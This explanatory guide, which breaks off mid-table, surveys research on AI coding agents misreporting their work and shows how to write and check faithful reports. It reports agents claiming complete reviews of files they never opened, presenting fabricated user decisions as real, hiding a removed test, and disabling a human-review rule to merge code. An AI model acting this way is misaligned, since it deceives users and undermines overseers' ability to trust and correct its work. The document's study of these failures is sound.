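The missing-image result suggests that a report format should leave room for an agent to say it couldn't run a check. GPT-5.2 gave deceptive answers 89% of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format such as a single integer, and 54% of the time when it could write more. GPT-5.1's rate was 34% either way. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 was putting the format ahead of admitting that it couldn't answer.

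Guo and colleagues found the same kind of pressure. When they removed the required answer format, concealment fell from 88% to 48% for one model, from 95% to 73% for another and from 88% to 53% for a third. Long chains of tasks also increased concealment, but by less. Agents told only to download a file disclosed a failed download somewhat more often than agents that also had to analyse it, perhaps because the analysis gave the second group something more positive to report. An agent should therefore record a blocked check before it moves on to the next step.

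Many teams ask agents for strict formats because a program has to read the reply. If the library's release script accepts only "pass" or "fail" for each group of tests, an agent that could not run the notice tests has no truthful answer to give for them. The script should also accept "blocked" and "not run", each with a reason, and hold the release until a person has read the reason.

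## Writing a report whose claims match the evidence

The library agent's final report covers the twelve missing tests in one paragraph. In the rest, the agent describes what it changed and checked, and it can easily claim more than its results show. For example, it saw four new tests pass but never watched a member try to renew a book.

### How much a result supports

Yang and colleagues require evidence to match a claim's object (this function, this page, this server), conditions (these inputs, with these services running) and state (for code, usually the version). If the claim goes further than the evidence on any of these, the agent has to narrow the claim or get more evidence.

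In one recorded session, an agent's evidence was about the wrong part of the interface. A user wanted a card on a web page to show the reason for an error directly instead of only in a tooltip. The agent edited a list on the Settings page and reported that the reason would "show inline below the model ID" in the card. The agent had made the edit, but the card came from separate code that it hadn't touched.

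At the library, the possible claims form a ladder. Each step up needs evidence that the steps below it don't supply:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I edited the renewal function" | The diff, which lists the changed lines | Yes |
| "The four new tests pass" | A run of those tests after the last edit | Yes |
| "None of the 228 older tests I ran has started to fail" | The baseline run and the final run, compared by test name | Yes |
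| "The website refuses a third renewal" | An attempt in a browser, on a site running the new code | No |
| "The new code is live" | A deployment record for this commit, and the version that the live server reports | No |
| "Renewals work in production" | Renewals on the live system after deployment, including third renewals and reserved books | No |

Even the evidence in the last row would cover only the renewals somebody had looked at. After a week of watching, a librarian could establish little more than "We saw no wrong renewals in the first week".

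An agent may still infer a command's normal effects, such as the file that an installation creates. An inference from a passing test to a working website is wrong much more often, so the agent should tell the reader when it makes one. It could write, "The website calls this function, so I expect it to refuse a third renewal too, but I haven't tried it."

An agent can also claim too little. If it has just read "230 passed", writing "The tests appear to pass" makes the reader doubt something the agent knows. Yang and colleagues propose that evaluators write three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one with too many hedges. A good scoring system would give all three the same credit for the work, but give the faithful one more credit for the reporting.

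### Three claims and what the evidence allowed

In one session, an agent ran Biome, a linter that also checks formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent's localization and build checks had succeeded, and it reported "All clean." But Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run did find a formatting error. The agent could have written:

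> The localization and build checks passed. Biome checked 236 files and applied no fixes. I filtered out the rest of its output, so I don't know whether it found problems.

An agent that gets as far as the last sentence will probably realize that it's easier to run Biome again without the filter.

The plugin that hung at startup was built for OpenCode, but the agent had tested it only with a mock client. The conditions of the test therefore didn't match the claim that the plugin "should start normally". The evidence allowed this:

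> The plugin initializes in 19 ms by itself with a mock client. I haven't started it in OpenCode, so it may still hang there.

In the third session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". It had a healthy deployment result, but the result named an older commit. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started. The agent could have written:

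> I pushed the fix. The latest deployment result I have is healthy, but it's for an earlier commit. I haven't seen the new version start.

Git gives every commit an ID, so the agent could have caught this by comparing the ID in the deployment result with the ID of its fix.

### Eleven kinds of unfaithful claim

These sessions come from *SWE-chat*, a collection of logs from real programming work. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gather the logs from open-source developers who install a recording tool and publish the recordings alongside their code. Each log contains the user's messages and the agent's replies and tool calls, so researchers can compare what an agent reported with what it did.

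Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 annotations that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, which gave them 395 claims. For 56 of these, the records didn't show clearly enough what had happened. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339 into four categories and eleven subtypes, with fairly good agreement (an average kappa of 0.757, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

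| Category and subtype | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Overstated task success** | **69.3%** | |
| Overstated completeness | 32.4% | "All changes are in place", but some controls on the page still had the old text boxes |
| Overstated handling of conditions | 20.9% | "All tasks complete", but the code skipped some of the tables it was meant to update |
| Intermediate result treated as proof that a feature works | 16.5% | The plugin tested with a mock client |
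| **Misreported observations** | **13.3%** | |
| Check outcomes | 6.2% | "All clean" from the filtered linter output |
| Action history | 3.8% | A tooltip reported in seven places, one of which never got it |
| Quantities | 3.2% | 14 pending to-dos reported, when there were 10 |
| **Faulty technical explanations** | **12.4%** | |
| Unsupported cause | 7.4% | A guess about silent audio, stated as fact |
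| Incorrect rule | 5.0% | A claim that a tool prints no closing message in a dry run, though the user had a dry run that printed one |
| **Misattributed evidence** | **8.3%** | |
| Wrong object | 3.8% | The Settings page edited, the card reported |
| Wrong version | 3.5% | The healthy deployment of an older commit |
| Wrong source | 0.9% | A piece of a web page traced to the wrong component |

Some claims have more than one label, so the category shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

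Reports that overstate success often come with passing tests. In the case of the skipped tables, the agent's task was to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of this passed. But if a table already had a composite key (one made from several columns), the code stopped before adding the indexes. The tests didn't reveal this fault, and the agent reported success for every case.

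The library's agent would make the same mistake if it wrote "Reserved books can't be renewed", because it hasn't tested a reservation made between two renewals.

### How often it happens and what follows

The 339 claims can't show how often agents write unfaithful reports, because each one comes from a problem that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a second sample of 500 random sessions, regardless of whether anyone had complained. They took one report from each session where they could, and had 435 left after excluding unsuitable ones. One researcher compared these reports with the preceding records, and another verified the judgements.

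Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

The two samples measure different things, so the 69.3% shouldn't be applied to the second one. Users probably notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong explanation of a bug that has gone away, so overstated success is probably overrepresented in the first sample. The 37% comes from SWE-chat, which covers early adopters working on public projects, and Yang and colleagues present it as a description of their sample rather than an estimate for all of SWE-chat. It may be too low even for the sample, since they left some claims unresolved and could have missed others. The first sample also reflects mainly one company's models. In the SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used, recorded from January to April 2026, Claude models wrote 94.9% of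 the responses with a recorded model.

The researchers also traced what happened after users objected, in 286 of the admitted cases:

| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool runs but excludes any time the user spent reading or testing before sending the next message. However, some of the follow-up would have been necessary anyway. In the case of the 225 passing tests and the push to the wrong repository, an honest report would have saved the user from discovering the problem, but the agent would still have had to find the right repository and push the work there.

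Counting user turns requires separating people's messages from other text. *RealSWE* (2026) reviewed the opening requests of SWE-chat sessions and found that agents or tools had produced more than half of the text recorded as the user's. Yang and colleagues counted only human messages, and they limited their analysis of users' feelings to messages whose speaker they could identify reliably.

In that analysis, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages about a reporting problem, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the first objections, the figure was still 30.71%. Some of this dissatisfaction was presumably about the software, which often still didn't work, and the comparison can't separate that from dissatisfaction with the reporting.

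### The library's final report

The agent has put its work in a commit on a separate branch, and nobody has deployed it. Its final report to the librarian could read:

> In the new tests, the system allows two renewals of a loan, refuses a third, and refuses to renew a book that another reader has reserved. The change isn't live yet. I added both rules to `loans/renewals.py` and four tests to `tests/test_renewals.py`, in commit `4e7b21c` on the branch `renewal-limit`. I didn't change or skip any existing test, or write special code for one. I ran `pytest --ignore=tests/test_notices.py` before the change and after my last edit. Before the change, 226 of 228 tests passed, and now 230 of 232 pass. The same two tests failed both times, with the same errors. One checks how the catalogue sorts accented names, and the other checks an old date format in the monthly report. I left out the 12 tests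 in `tests/test_notices.py` because they email real readers, so I don't know whether they passed before or whether overdue notices show the right date after a renewal. Running them with `pytest tests/test_notices.py` will send 12 emails. I also haven't tested the message that members see on the website after a refusal, two renewal requests arriving at once, or a reservation made between the first and second renewals. Some loans already have more than two renewals, and your request didn't mention them. I wrote the code to keep their current due dates and refuse further renewals, but I haven't tested such a loan. Is that what you want?

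The librarian learns from the first paragraph what the result is and that her members won't see it yet. If she stops reading there, she has missed some details but hasn't learned anything false. The words "in the new tests" limit the first sentence to what the agent observed. In the last paragraph, "I wrote the code to" keeps the claim on the lowest step of the ladder, because the agent has only the code as evidence.

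Unlike the librarian, a developer also needs the commands and commit ID to repeat the runs on the same code, and the names of the two old failures to recognize them later.

### The same work in a bad report

Here is how an agent could describe the same session badly:

> Done! Members can now renew a loan at most twice, and reserved books are fully protected. All tests pass except for two flaky ones unrelated to this change. Overdue notices are unaffected, and I also handled loans that already have extra renewals. Ready for production!

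| Claim | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Members can now renew a loan at most twice" | The live system still runs the old code, so members can renew as often as before |
| "reserved books are fully protected" | The test covers one situation, and the agent knows of another that it hasn't tested |
| "All tests pass except for two" | Twelve tests didn't run, and the reader would assume that they passed |
| "flaky" | Both tests failed in both runs with the same errors, so nothing suggests that they fail at random |
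| "unrelated to this change" | The baseline run supports this, but the report doesn't mention the run, so the reader has to take the agent's word |
| "Overdue notices are unaffected" | The agent didn't run the tests written to check this |
| "I also handled loans that already have extra renewals" | The agent made a choice for the library without saying what it chose, and didn't test it |
| "Ready for production!" | This depends on the claims above and on a decision that belongs to the library |

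The report also leaves out the commands, the commit and the other untested cases. The notices may well be fine, and the reservation rule may cover every situation, but the librarian can't tell which claims are based on a test.

The bad report is much shorter and more pleasant to read, but a faithful report can also be short: "Both new rules pass their tests, but they aren't live yet. Of the 232 tests I ran, 230 pass, and the other two were already failing before I started. I didn't run the 12 notice tests because they email readers. I also need your decision on loans with more than two renewals." This short version leaves out several gaps, so the agent should link it to the full one.

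### Commit messages and pull requests

The commit message stays in the project's history even if the final report disappears with the conversation. Someone reading the message two years later will want to know what changed, why, and what the agent tested. "Limit loans to two renewals and refuse reserved books; notice tests not run" would be more useful to that reader than "Fix renewals".

A test result applies to a commit only if the commit contains the code that the agent tested. If the library's agent forgets to add `tests/test_renewals.py`, it will see 230 tests pass in its own folder, but a colleague who downloads the commit will find only 228. The agent should run `git status`, which lists files it has left out, before it reports the commit's test results.

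A claim about a pull request can become out of date when the pull request changes. In another case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent pushed a fix to a branch and reported that it was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. The agent could have written, "I pushed the fix to the branch, but the pull request had already merged without it."

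*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. An automatic score flagged 1.7% of them as highly inconsistent, using simple signs such as whether a pull request whose description mentions tests also changes test files. In a hand-labelled sample, the score flagged only 55% of the clearly inconsistent descriptions. It also wasn't designed to detect when a healthy deployment is running the wrong version.

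The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was a "phantom change", which appears in the description but not in the code. 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text. An agent could easily produce a phantom change by writing the description from its plan. It should instead write from the diff between its branch and the main one, and revise the description after later commits.

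Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. For GitHub Copilot, which accounted for more than half of the flagged requests, the rate was 3.4%. Bad descriptions may have put reviewers off, but many of the flagged requests were probably unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", and reviewers would reject an empty change even if it had a good description.

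*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable, finding that agents' descriptions generally agree with their edits. But it measured the overall similarity between a description and the code, which one false sentence in an otherwise accurate description would hardly affect. Gong and colleagues tried a similarity measure of this general kind and found it poor at identifying inconsistent descriptions.

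### Notes for the next agent

Long jobs often pass from one agent session to another. Anthropic describes clearing the conversation and starting a fresh agent with a handoff file that contains the state of the work and the next steps. The file has to contain enough for the new agent to continue. The new agent can read the code, but it can't see what the old agent tested unless that agent wrote it down.

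One common format is a list of features with a flag for each. AI Engineer, a conference series for programmers, describes an Anthropic design in which the first agent creates a feature list, a progress file and flags that record whether each feature passes its tests. A flag is easy for a program to read, but it doesn't show which tests passed or on which version. Suppose a second agent moves the library's loans to a new database next month. If it reads only `"renewal_limit": "passes"`, it may not realize that the tests ran against the old database.

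Yang and colleagues recommend that progress records keep established results together with their evidence, and list pending checks separately. The library's agent could leave this note:

> The four renewal tests pass at commit `4e7b21c` (`pytest tests/test_renewals.py`). I have yet to run the 12 notice tests, which need approval because they email readers. I also have yet to check the refusal message on the website, simultaneous renewals, a reservation between two renewals, and a loan that already has more than two renewals.

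If a later agent finds a mistake in the note, it should tell the user and correct the note so that the next session doesn't start from the same mistake. It should identify the claim it is replacing, keep whatever was right, and add any work that remains.

It is hard to tell how often errors spread this way. Tang and colleagues found that when a session had a breakdown between developer and agent, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% when the earlier session had none. A misleading note could contribute to the difference, but so could a difficult project or a demanding developer.

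### Passing on a subagent's claims

A main agent may have to report work that it didn't see. According to Baumann and colleagues, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Each time one agent passes a report to another, a qualification can be lost. This happened in the silent audio case, where the main agent reported a subagent's guess as fact.

Suppose the library's agent asks a subagent whether any other code renews loans, and the subagent replies that none does. The main agent has evidence that the subagent wrote this, but it doesn't know where the subagent looked. It can search the project itself, which takes seconds. If it doesn't, it should write, "A subagent found no other code that renews loans. I haven't repeated the search." The main agent can also ask every subagent to return the commands it ran, their output and the commit it worked on,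 so that such claims are easier to check.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a lead agent that skipped this step in a task outside programming. The agent accepted text that another agent had quoted from websites, and filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. The study also found that one agent's false report of having no access could spread through the group and stop the others from trying again, so falsely reporting that a task is impossible can do as much harm as falsely reporting that it is done.

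Status words lose even more detail than summaries. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), worker agents end each attempt with a status such as DONE, BLOCKED or INFEASIBLE. Any of these can be wrong, so a separate mechanism decides whether the work meets its objective. A main agent without such a mechanism should take DONE to mean only that the subagent has stopped, and check the work before reporting it as finished.

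A claim about a fix should also give the right location, because other agents may go there to check it. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, looked for ten code fixes that a coordinating account had announced to other agents on a shared platform. They couldn't confirm four of them in the file named in the announcement. According to the paper's breakdown, they found the expected code for all four, although the abstract suggests that some fixes may not exist. Two were in a different file, one was in a different folder, and the researchers couldn't explain why their check had failed for the last. An agent that followed the announcements for the first two would have opened the wrong file. The study is tiny, the researchers checked everything themselves, and one of them operated the account that made the announcements.

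## How often agents' reports overstate what was done

Published rates of overstated reports range from under 2% to about 80%. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted and what they divided by, so the same agent could have very different rates in different studies.

Suppose the library gives its agent 100 jobs over a year. The agent leaves part of the work undone in 50 of them and doesn't say so in 30 of those. The librarian notices 10 of the 30 and complains, and she also makes 30 complaints about other things. In 2 of the 30, the undisclosed gap damages the live system. A researcher could correctly report a rate of 30% (of all jobs), 60% (of unfinished jobs), 25% (of complaints) or 2% (of all jobs, counting only severe cases). The librarian would probably care most about the 30%, because it is the chance that her next report will mislead her.

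### What developers complained about

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns in which the developer corrected the agent or objected. The sessions came from SWE-chat and from SpecStory, a tool that saves agent conversations as text files, which some developers publish with their code. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed 29,896 breakdowns. A second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two annotators checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

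The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the breakdowns and violated an explicit constraint in 38.33%. In 27.56% of the misreporting cases, the agent had also violated a constraint, as when it reported that it had met a developer's condition but visibly hadn't.

The 22.58% comes to about 3,640 breakdowns, or 18 for every 100 sessions. Some sessions may have had several, so developers objected to a false report in at most 18% of sessions. The agents may have written many more false reports that nobody challenged.

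The count also depends on what qualifies as an objection. Baumann and colleagues, as cited by Tang and colleagues, found that users push back against an agent's output in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues used a much stricter filter and counted about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns in command-line sessions.

Misreporting made up 26.66% of breakdowns at the command line and 20.36% in code editors such as Cursor. But breakdowns overall were less frequent at the command line, at 0.051 per user turn against 0.132 in editors. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 1.4 complaints about misreporting per 100 user turns at the command line and 2.7 in editors. Command-line users tend to delegate larger jobs, so each turn covers more work and the users may see less of it. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that command-line agents report more accurately.

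Misreporting also grew as a share of breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026, but breakdowns per user turn fell, so misreporting may still have become less frequent. For example, if breakdowns fell from 100 to 60 for the same number of user turns and misreporting's share rose from 20% to 25%, misreporting would fall from 20 cases to 15.

The growth in misreporting's share of breakdowns is uncertain. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of session separately, that share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The share of constraint violations rose significantly in both. Part of the overall rise in misreporting's share may come from the changing mix of sessions, because command-line sessions became more common late in the period and misreporting makes up a larger share of their breakdowns.

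### Severe cases in whole sessions

A language model can search transcripts for false claims that no developer challenged. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research lab Transluce, used Claude Opus 5 to check 8,600 real sessions for "overselling", meaning statements that make an agent's work look more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. The model found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff.

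A case counted as severe if the agent's behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. Listing the "Memories" link as "Verified working" without seeing it was overselling under these rules, but not severe.

In one severe case, an agent had to ask the user questions about a project and record the answers for later agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply all sixteen times. The agent wrote down a dozen product decisions anyway, committed the file and presented them in a summary as the user's decisions. The user replied that they were confused about where the answers came from.

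Zhang designed the process to avoid false accusations. For every case the judge marked as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decided whether the verdict should stand. An honest mistake, such as misreading a log that looked like a pass, didn't count as severe. The judge also had more trouble with omissions than with false statements, because it had to search the whole transcript for something that wasn't there. The 1.8% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, even for severe cases.

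The difference between the two collections, about 86 sessions against a handful, is too large to be due to chance. The people, projects and models probably all differed, so we can't tell why Transluce's rate was so low.

Zhang also measured how often agents weakened a review or a check without permission, and found severe cases in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Doing this can make a true report misleading. In one case, the project used continuous integration (CI), a service that runs checks automatically, and the agent told its user, "Both CI runs green. Merging now." The agent then switched off the rule that required a human reviewer, merged its work and switched the rule back on. The checks had passed, but the user couldn't tell from the message that nobody had reviewed the code.

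Almost half of the severe cases of this second behaviour came from one user, perhaps because that user's instructions required unusually many reviews. A rate based on a few dozen sessions can therefore depend heavily on which users contributed logs.

### Files that the agent never opened

Researchers who study real sessions often have to work out afterwards what the agent should have done. Smyth and colleagues avoided this by setting the tasks themselves. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a set of files to review and asks for a short report, including how it scoped the review. A program then determines which files the agent opened.

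The five tasks include a security audit of 100 files, a release decision on 221 files of payment code, and a sprint plan (a software team's plan for its next few weeks) based on 519 documents. Each task's files fit within the amount of text that each of the main commercial models can take in at once. The largest set uses 76% of the smallest model's limit, so these agents didn't skip files for lack of room.

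The program first finds the lines in each file that appear in no other file. A file counts as "touched" if at least one such line reaches the agent or one of its subagents in a tool result. For example, if the library's agent searches its project for "reserved" and gets back one line that exists only in `loans/renewals.py`, that file counts as touched, even if the agent never sees the rest of it. Listing the file's name or compiling it doesn't count, because neither shows the agent the file's contents.

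This standard is generous, because in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. The agent read every unique line in only 19.3% of all runs.

If an agent missed a file, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared its report with the list of untouched files and sorted it into one of these groups:

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| False claim of a complete review | Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 "in full" |
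| Gap left out | GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but hadn't opened 85 of them |
| Gap disclosed | Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line, and called the unread ones "the main gap" in its account |

Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 1,140 times in total. In 774 of these runs, or 67.9%, the agent missed at least one file. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of the 774, didn't mention the gap in 213 and disclosed it in 152. If both false claims and omissions count as misleading, the agent misled in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 54.6% of all runs.

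It seems fair to count the omissions, even though GPT-5.6 Terra's statement was true and a reviewer can sensibly search a large project instead of reading all of it. The prompt had asked how the agent scoped its review, and a reader would easily take "all 221 modules" to mean that the agent had looked inside them. Without the omissions, the rate is still 35.9% of all runs.

When the researchers had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report contained a false claim or only failed to mention the gap. However, repeating the assessment with the same judge wouldn't reveal a consistent bias.

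### Differences between the models

The figures below are percentages of each model's runs. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Missed at least one file | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap out | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
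| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |
| All runs | 67.9 | 35.9 | 18.7 | 13.3 |

A ranking of these models would depend on whether omissions count as well as false claims. Grok 4.6 has by far the lowest rate, 8%, if only false claims count. If omissions count too, its rate is 62%, the same as Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude Opus 5 never silently omitted a gap, but it made false claims in more than a third of its runs. Among incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

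Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures aren't comparable with the others because it refused the three code reviews on security grounds. Its 40 runs cover only the two document tasks, where agents generally read the smallest share of the text. Each model's figures also partly reflect the program it ran in. The commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, while the four downloadable models at the bottom of the list all ran in Claude Code.

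None of these rates is a good estimate for coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks and deliberately made them demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse. An agent that changes one function and runs a short test suite has much less tedious work to skip.

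### Missed defects

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as full payment-card numbers stored in a database or a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. The researchers checked which ones each report mentioned:

| Type of run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left the gap out | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Disclosed the gap | 76.8% |

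Runs with a false claim missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. In one run with a false claim, Claude Fable 5 reported that it had read "the full service source" of a billing system, but it had opened 41 of 100 files. It found none of the four defects, three of which were in files it had never opened.

The false claim didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the others. The honest runs missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot. The 1.8-fold difference pools all five tasks, so the mix of tasks might affect it too.

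A missed defect does more damage when an agent overstates what it checked, because the reader is less likely to have the work checked again. If an agent reads 74 of 240 proofs but claims to have read them all, the reader will probably sign them off, whereas an accurate report would have let the reader arrange for another reviewer to read the other 166.

### When subagents do the reading

An agent might skip files because it has too much to read alone. Smyth and colleagues tested this with 1,200 further runs on six Claude and GPT models. The agent had to use subagents in half of the runs and wasn't allowed to in the other half.

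| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last two rows use the same reports, but one rate rises while the other falls. With subagents, agents finished many more reviews, so there were fewer gaps to disclose, but they disclosed the remaining gaps less often. A team that wants fewer misleading reports would do better with subagents on these tasks, but it shouldn't expect the agent to mention when a review is incomplete.

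The change varied by model. Claude Opus 5 left 6 reviews incomplete when it had to delegate, down from 28, so its 83% rate of misleading reports in that condition is only 5 of 6. Claude Sonnet 5 left 57 incomplete, down from 74, but its misleading reports rose from 45 to 48.

### Whether the agent had the facts

Smyth and colleagues call a report an overclaim if it is contradicted by evidence in the agent's context (the text the model has received during the session). The definition doesn't require the agent to know that its claim is false, and the evidence on whether agents do know is indirect and mixed.

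Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Simply losing count wouldn't explain this, because it should make false claims most common when agents had missed only a few files out of hundreds. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 proofs and used no subagents, so it can't have been relying on a subagent's account of the other 239.

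Some agents record what they did in their reasoning (text that a model produces before its answer) but leave it out of the report. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent was updating a set of tests and couldn't get one of them to work. Its reasoning included "There's one test that I removed". In its report to the user, the section headed "Integration Tests Converted" had a green check mark and a list of converted tests but didn't mention the removal. Similarly, in Ghosh's experiment with faulty tests, agents that hadn't volunteered a special case disclosed it once he asked.

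In other cases, the reasoning contains the same error as the report. After each empty reply from the broken question tool, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a specific choice. When the user questioned the answers, the agent admitted that it had made up all the decisions, but this doesn't show whether it knew that when it wrote the summary.

Another possibility comes from the proof review, in which researchers gave a model one defective proof and asked it to sign off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly without noting the change. The reports from those runs also claimed that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step had none and was the only such step. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may reconstruct a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. If so, it could make a false claim about its checking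 without detecting anything wrong. They present this as an interpretation, not an established mechanism.

### Comparing the rates

| Study | Unit | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Transluce's own sessions | Session | Severe overselling | 3,627 sessions | 0.1% |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | Session | Severe overselling | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Breakdown | The agent misreports its own work and the developer objects | 16,118 breakdowns | 22.58% |
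| Smyth and colleagues | Run | False claim of a complete review | 1,140 runs | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Report | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports | 37.24% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Run | False claim or undisclosed gap | 1,140 runs | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete run | False claim or undisclosed gap | 774 incomplete runs | 80.4% |

The 37% and the 1.8% both come from SWE-chat, but they differ mainly because they use different thresholds. Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, including a wrong number of to-dos or an unsupported explanation of a bug, while the 1.8% covers only flagrant or seriously harmful cases. The 1.8% is also counted by session rather than by report, but that can't explain the gap, because a session can contain several reports, which would tend to raise the rate. The 37% is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether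 to believe every sentence of a report. The 1.8% is closer to how often a false report might lead to a serious incident, though it also includes flagrant claims that did little damage.

The choice of tasks can raise or lower the measured rate of overstatement. SWE-chat includes whatever its users were doing, so in some sessions the agent had little opportunity to overstate its work. OverclaimBench consists entirely of long, tedious reviews. Guo and colleagues gave agents impossible tasks, and the average concealment rate ranged from 54% to 76% across their five situations.

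Studies also differ in what they compare the report with. According to Smyth and colleagues, Laksh Advani (2026) looks for "false success", in which an agent claims completion but the final state of its environment contradicts this. OverclaimBench compares the claim with the agent's actions instead. Suppose the library's agent never runs the four renewal tests, reports that they pass, and happens to have written correct code. Only a comparison with actions would catch the false claim. Now suppose the agent runs all four tests and truthfully reports four passes, but has broken renewals in a way the tests don't cover. If it also states that "renewals now work", a comparison with outcomes would count that as false success, while a comparison with actions might find no fault because the agent did everything it reported.

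### "Tests passed" when none ran

None of these studies gives a separate rate for agents that claim passing tests without running any. OverclaimBench measures claims about reading, and its rates may not apply to testing because opening 519 documents takes many steps, while running a test suite often takes one short command, so an agent saves less by skipping it.

Under Zhang's definition of overselling, an agent's report that tests pass is unsupported if the judge finds no test run in the transcript. But the 1.8% figure also includes false claims about deployments, approvals and much else. Tang and colleagues likewise group false claims about tests with those about uploads and deployments.

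Yang and colleagues attribute 6.2% of admitted claims, or about 21 of 339, to misreported check outcomes. Some of those checks did run, as with the linter whose output the agent had filtered. The 6.2% covers only claims that users had challenged, not reports in general.

The closest match is Ghosh's experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote five reports of passing tests before any test had run. The model corrected all five before it finished, so the experiment shows that a model can report passing tests before running them, but not that users often receive such reports.

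Dhuri's comparison of rules files also provides direct evidence that agents usually run their tests. Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before the final message in all 288 steps. If the steps were independent, the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials) would put the true rate of skipped tests below about 1%. They weren't independent, because they came from two agents working on the same 20 small applications. The tests were also quick to run, and agents could skip tests more often in a project where they take an hour or need a password.

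Agents can also report test results exactly. Zhang gives an example of a report that doesn't oversell. An agent restored some missing settings, ran the tests, and reported that 256 passed and that the command had left out 8 integration tests. This matched the output.

Agents can run the tests and still overstate what the results show. With Dhuri's rules file, Codex CLI overclaimed 11 times, each time after running its tests.

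## Checking an agent's report before accepting the work

The library's developer has read the agent's final report and must decide whether to merge commit `4e7b21c` into the main code. The developer can check most of the report by running a few commands and visiting a test copy of the website. Published error rates can't show whether this particular report is accurate.

### Claims, records and the right commit

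The developer begins by listing the claims that affect the decision, and where the evidence for each should be:

| Claim | Where to look |
|---|---|
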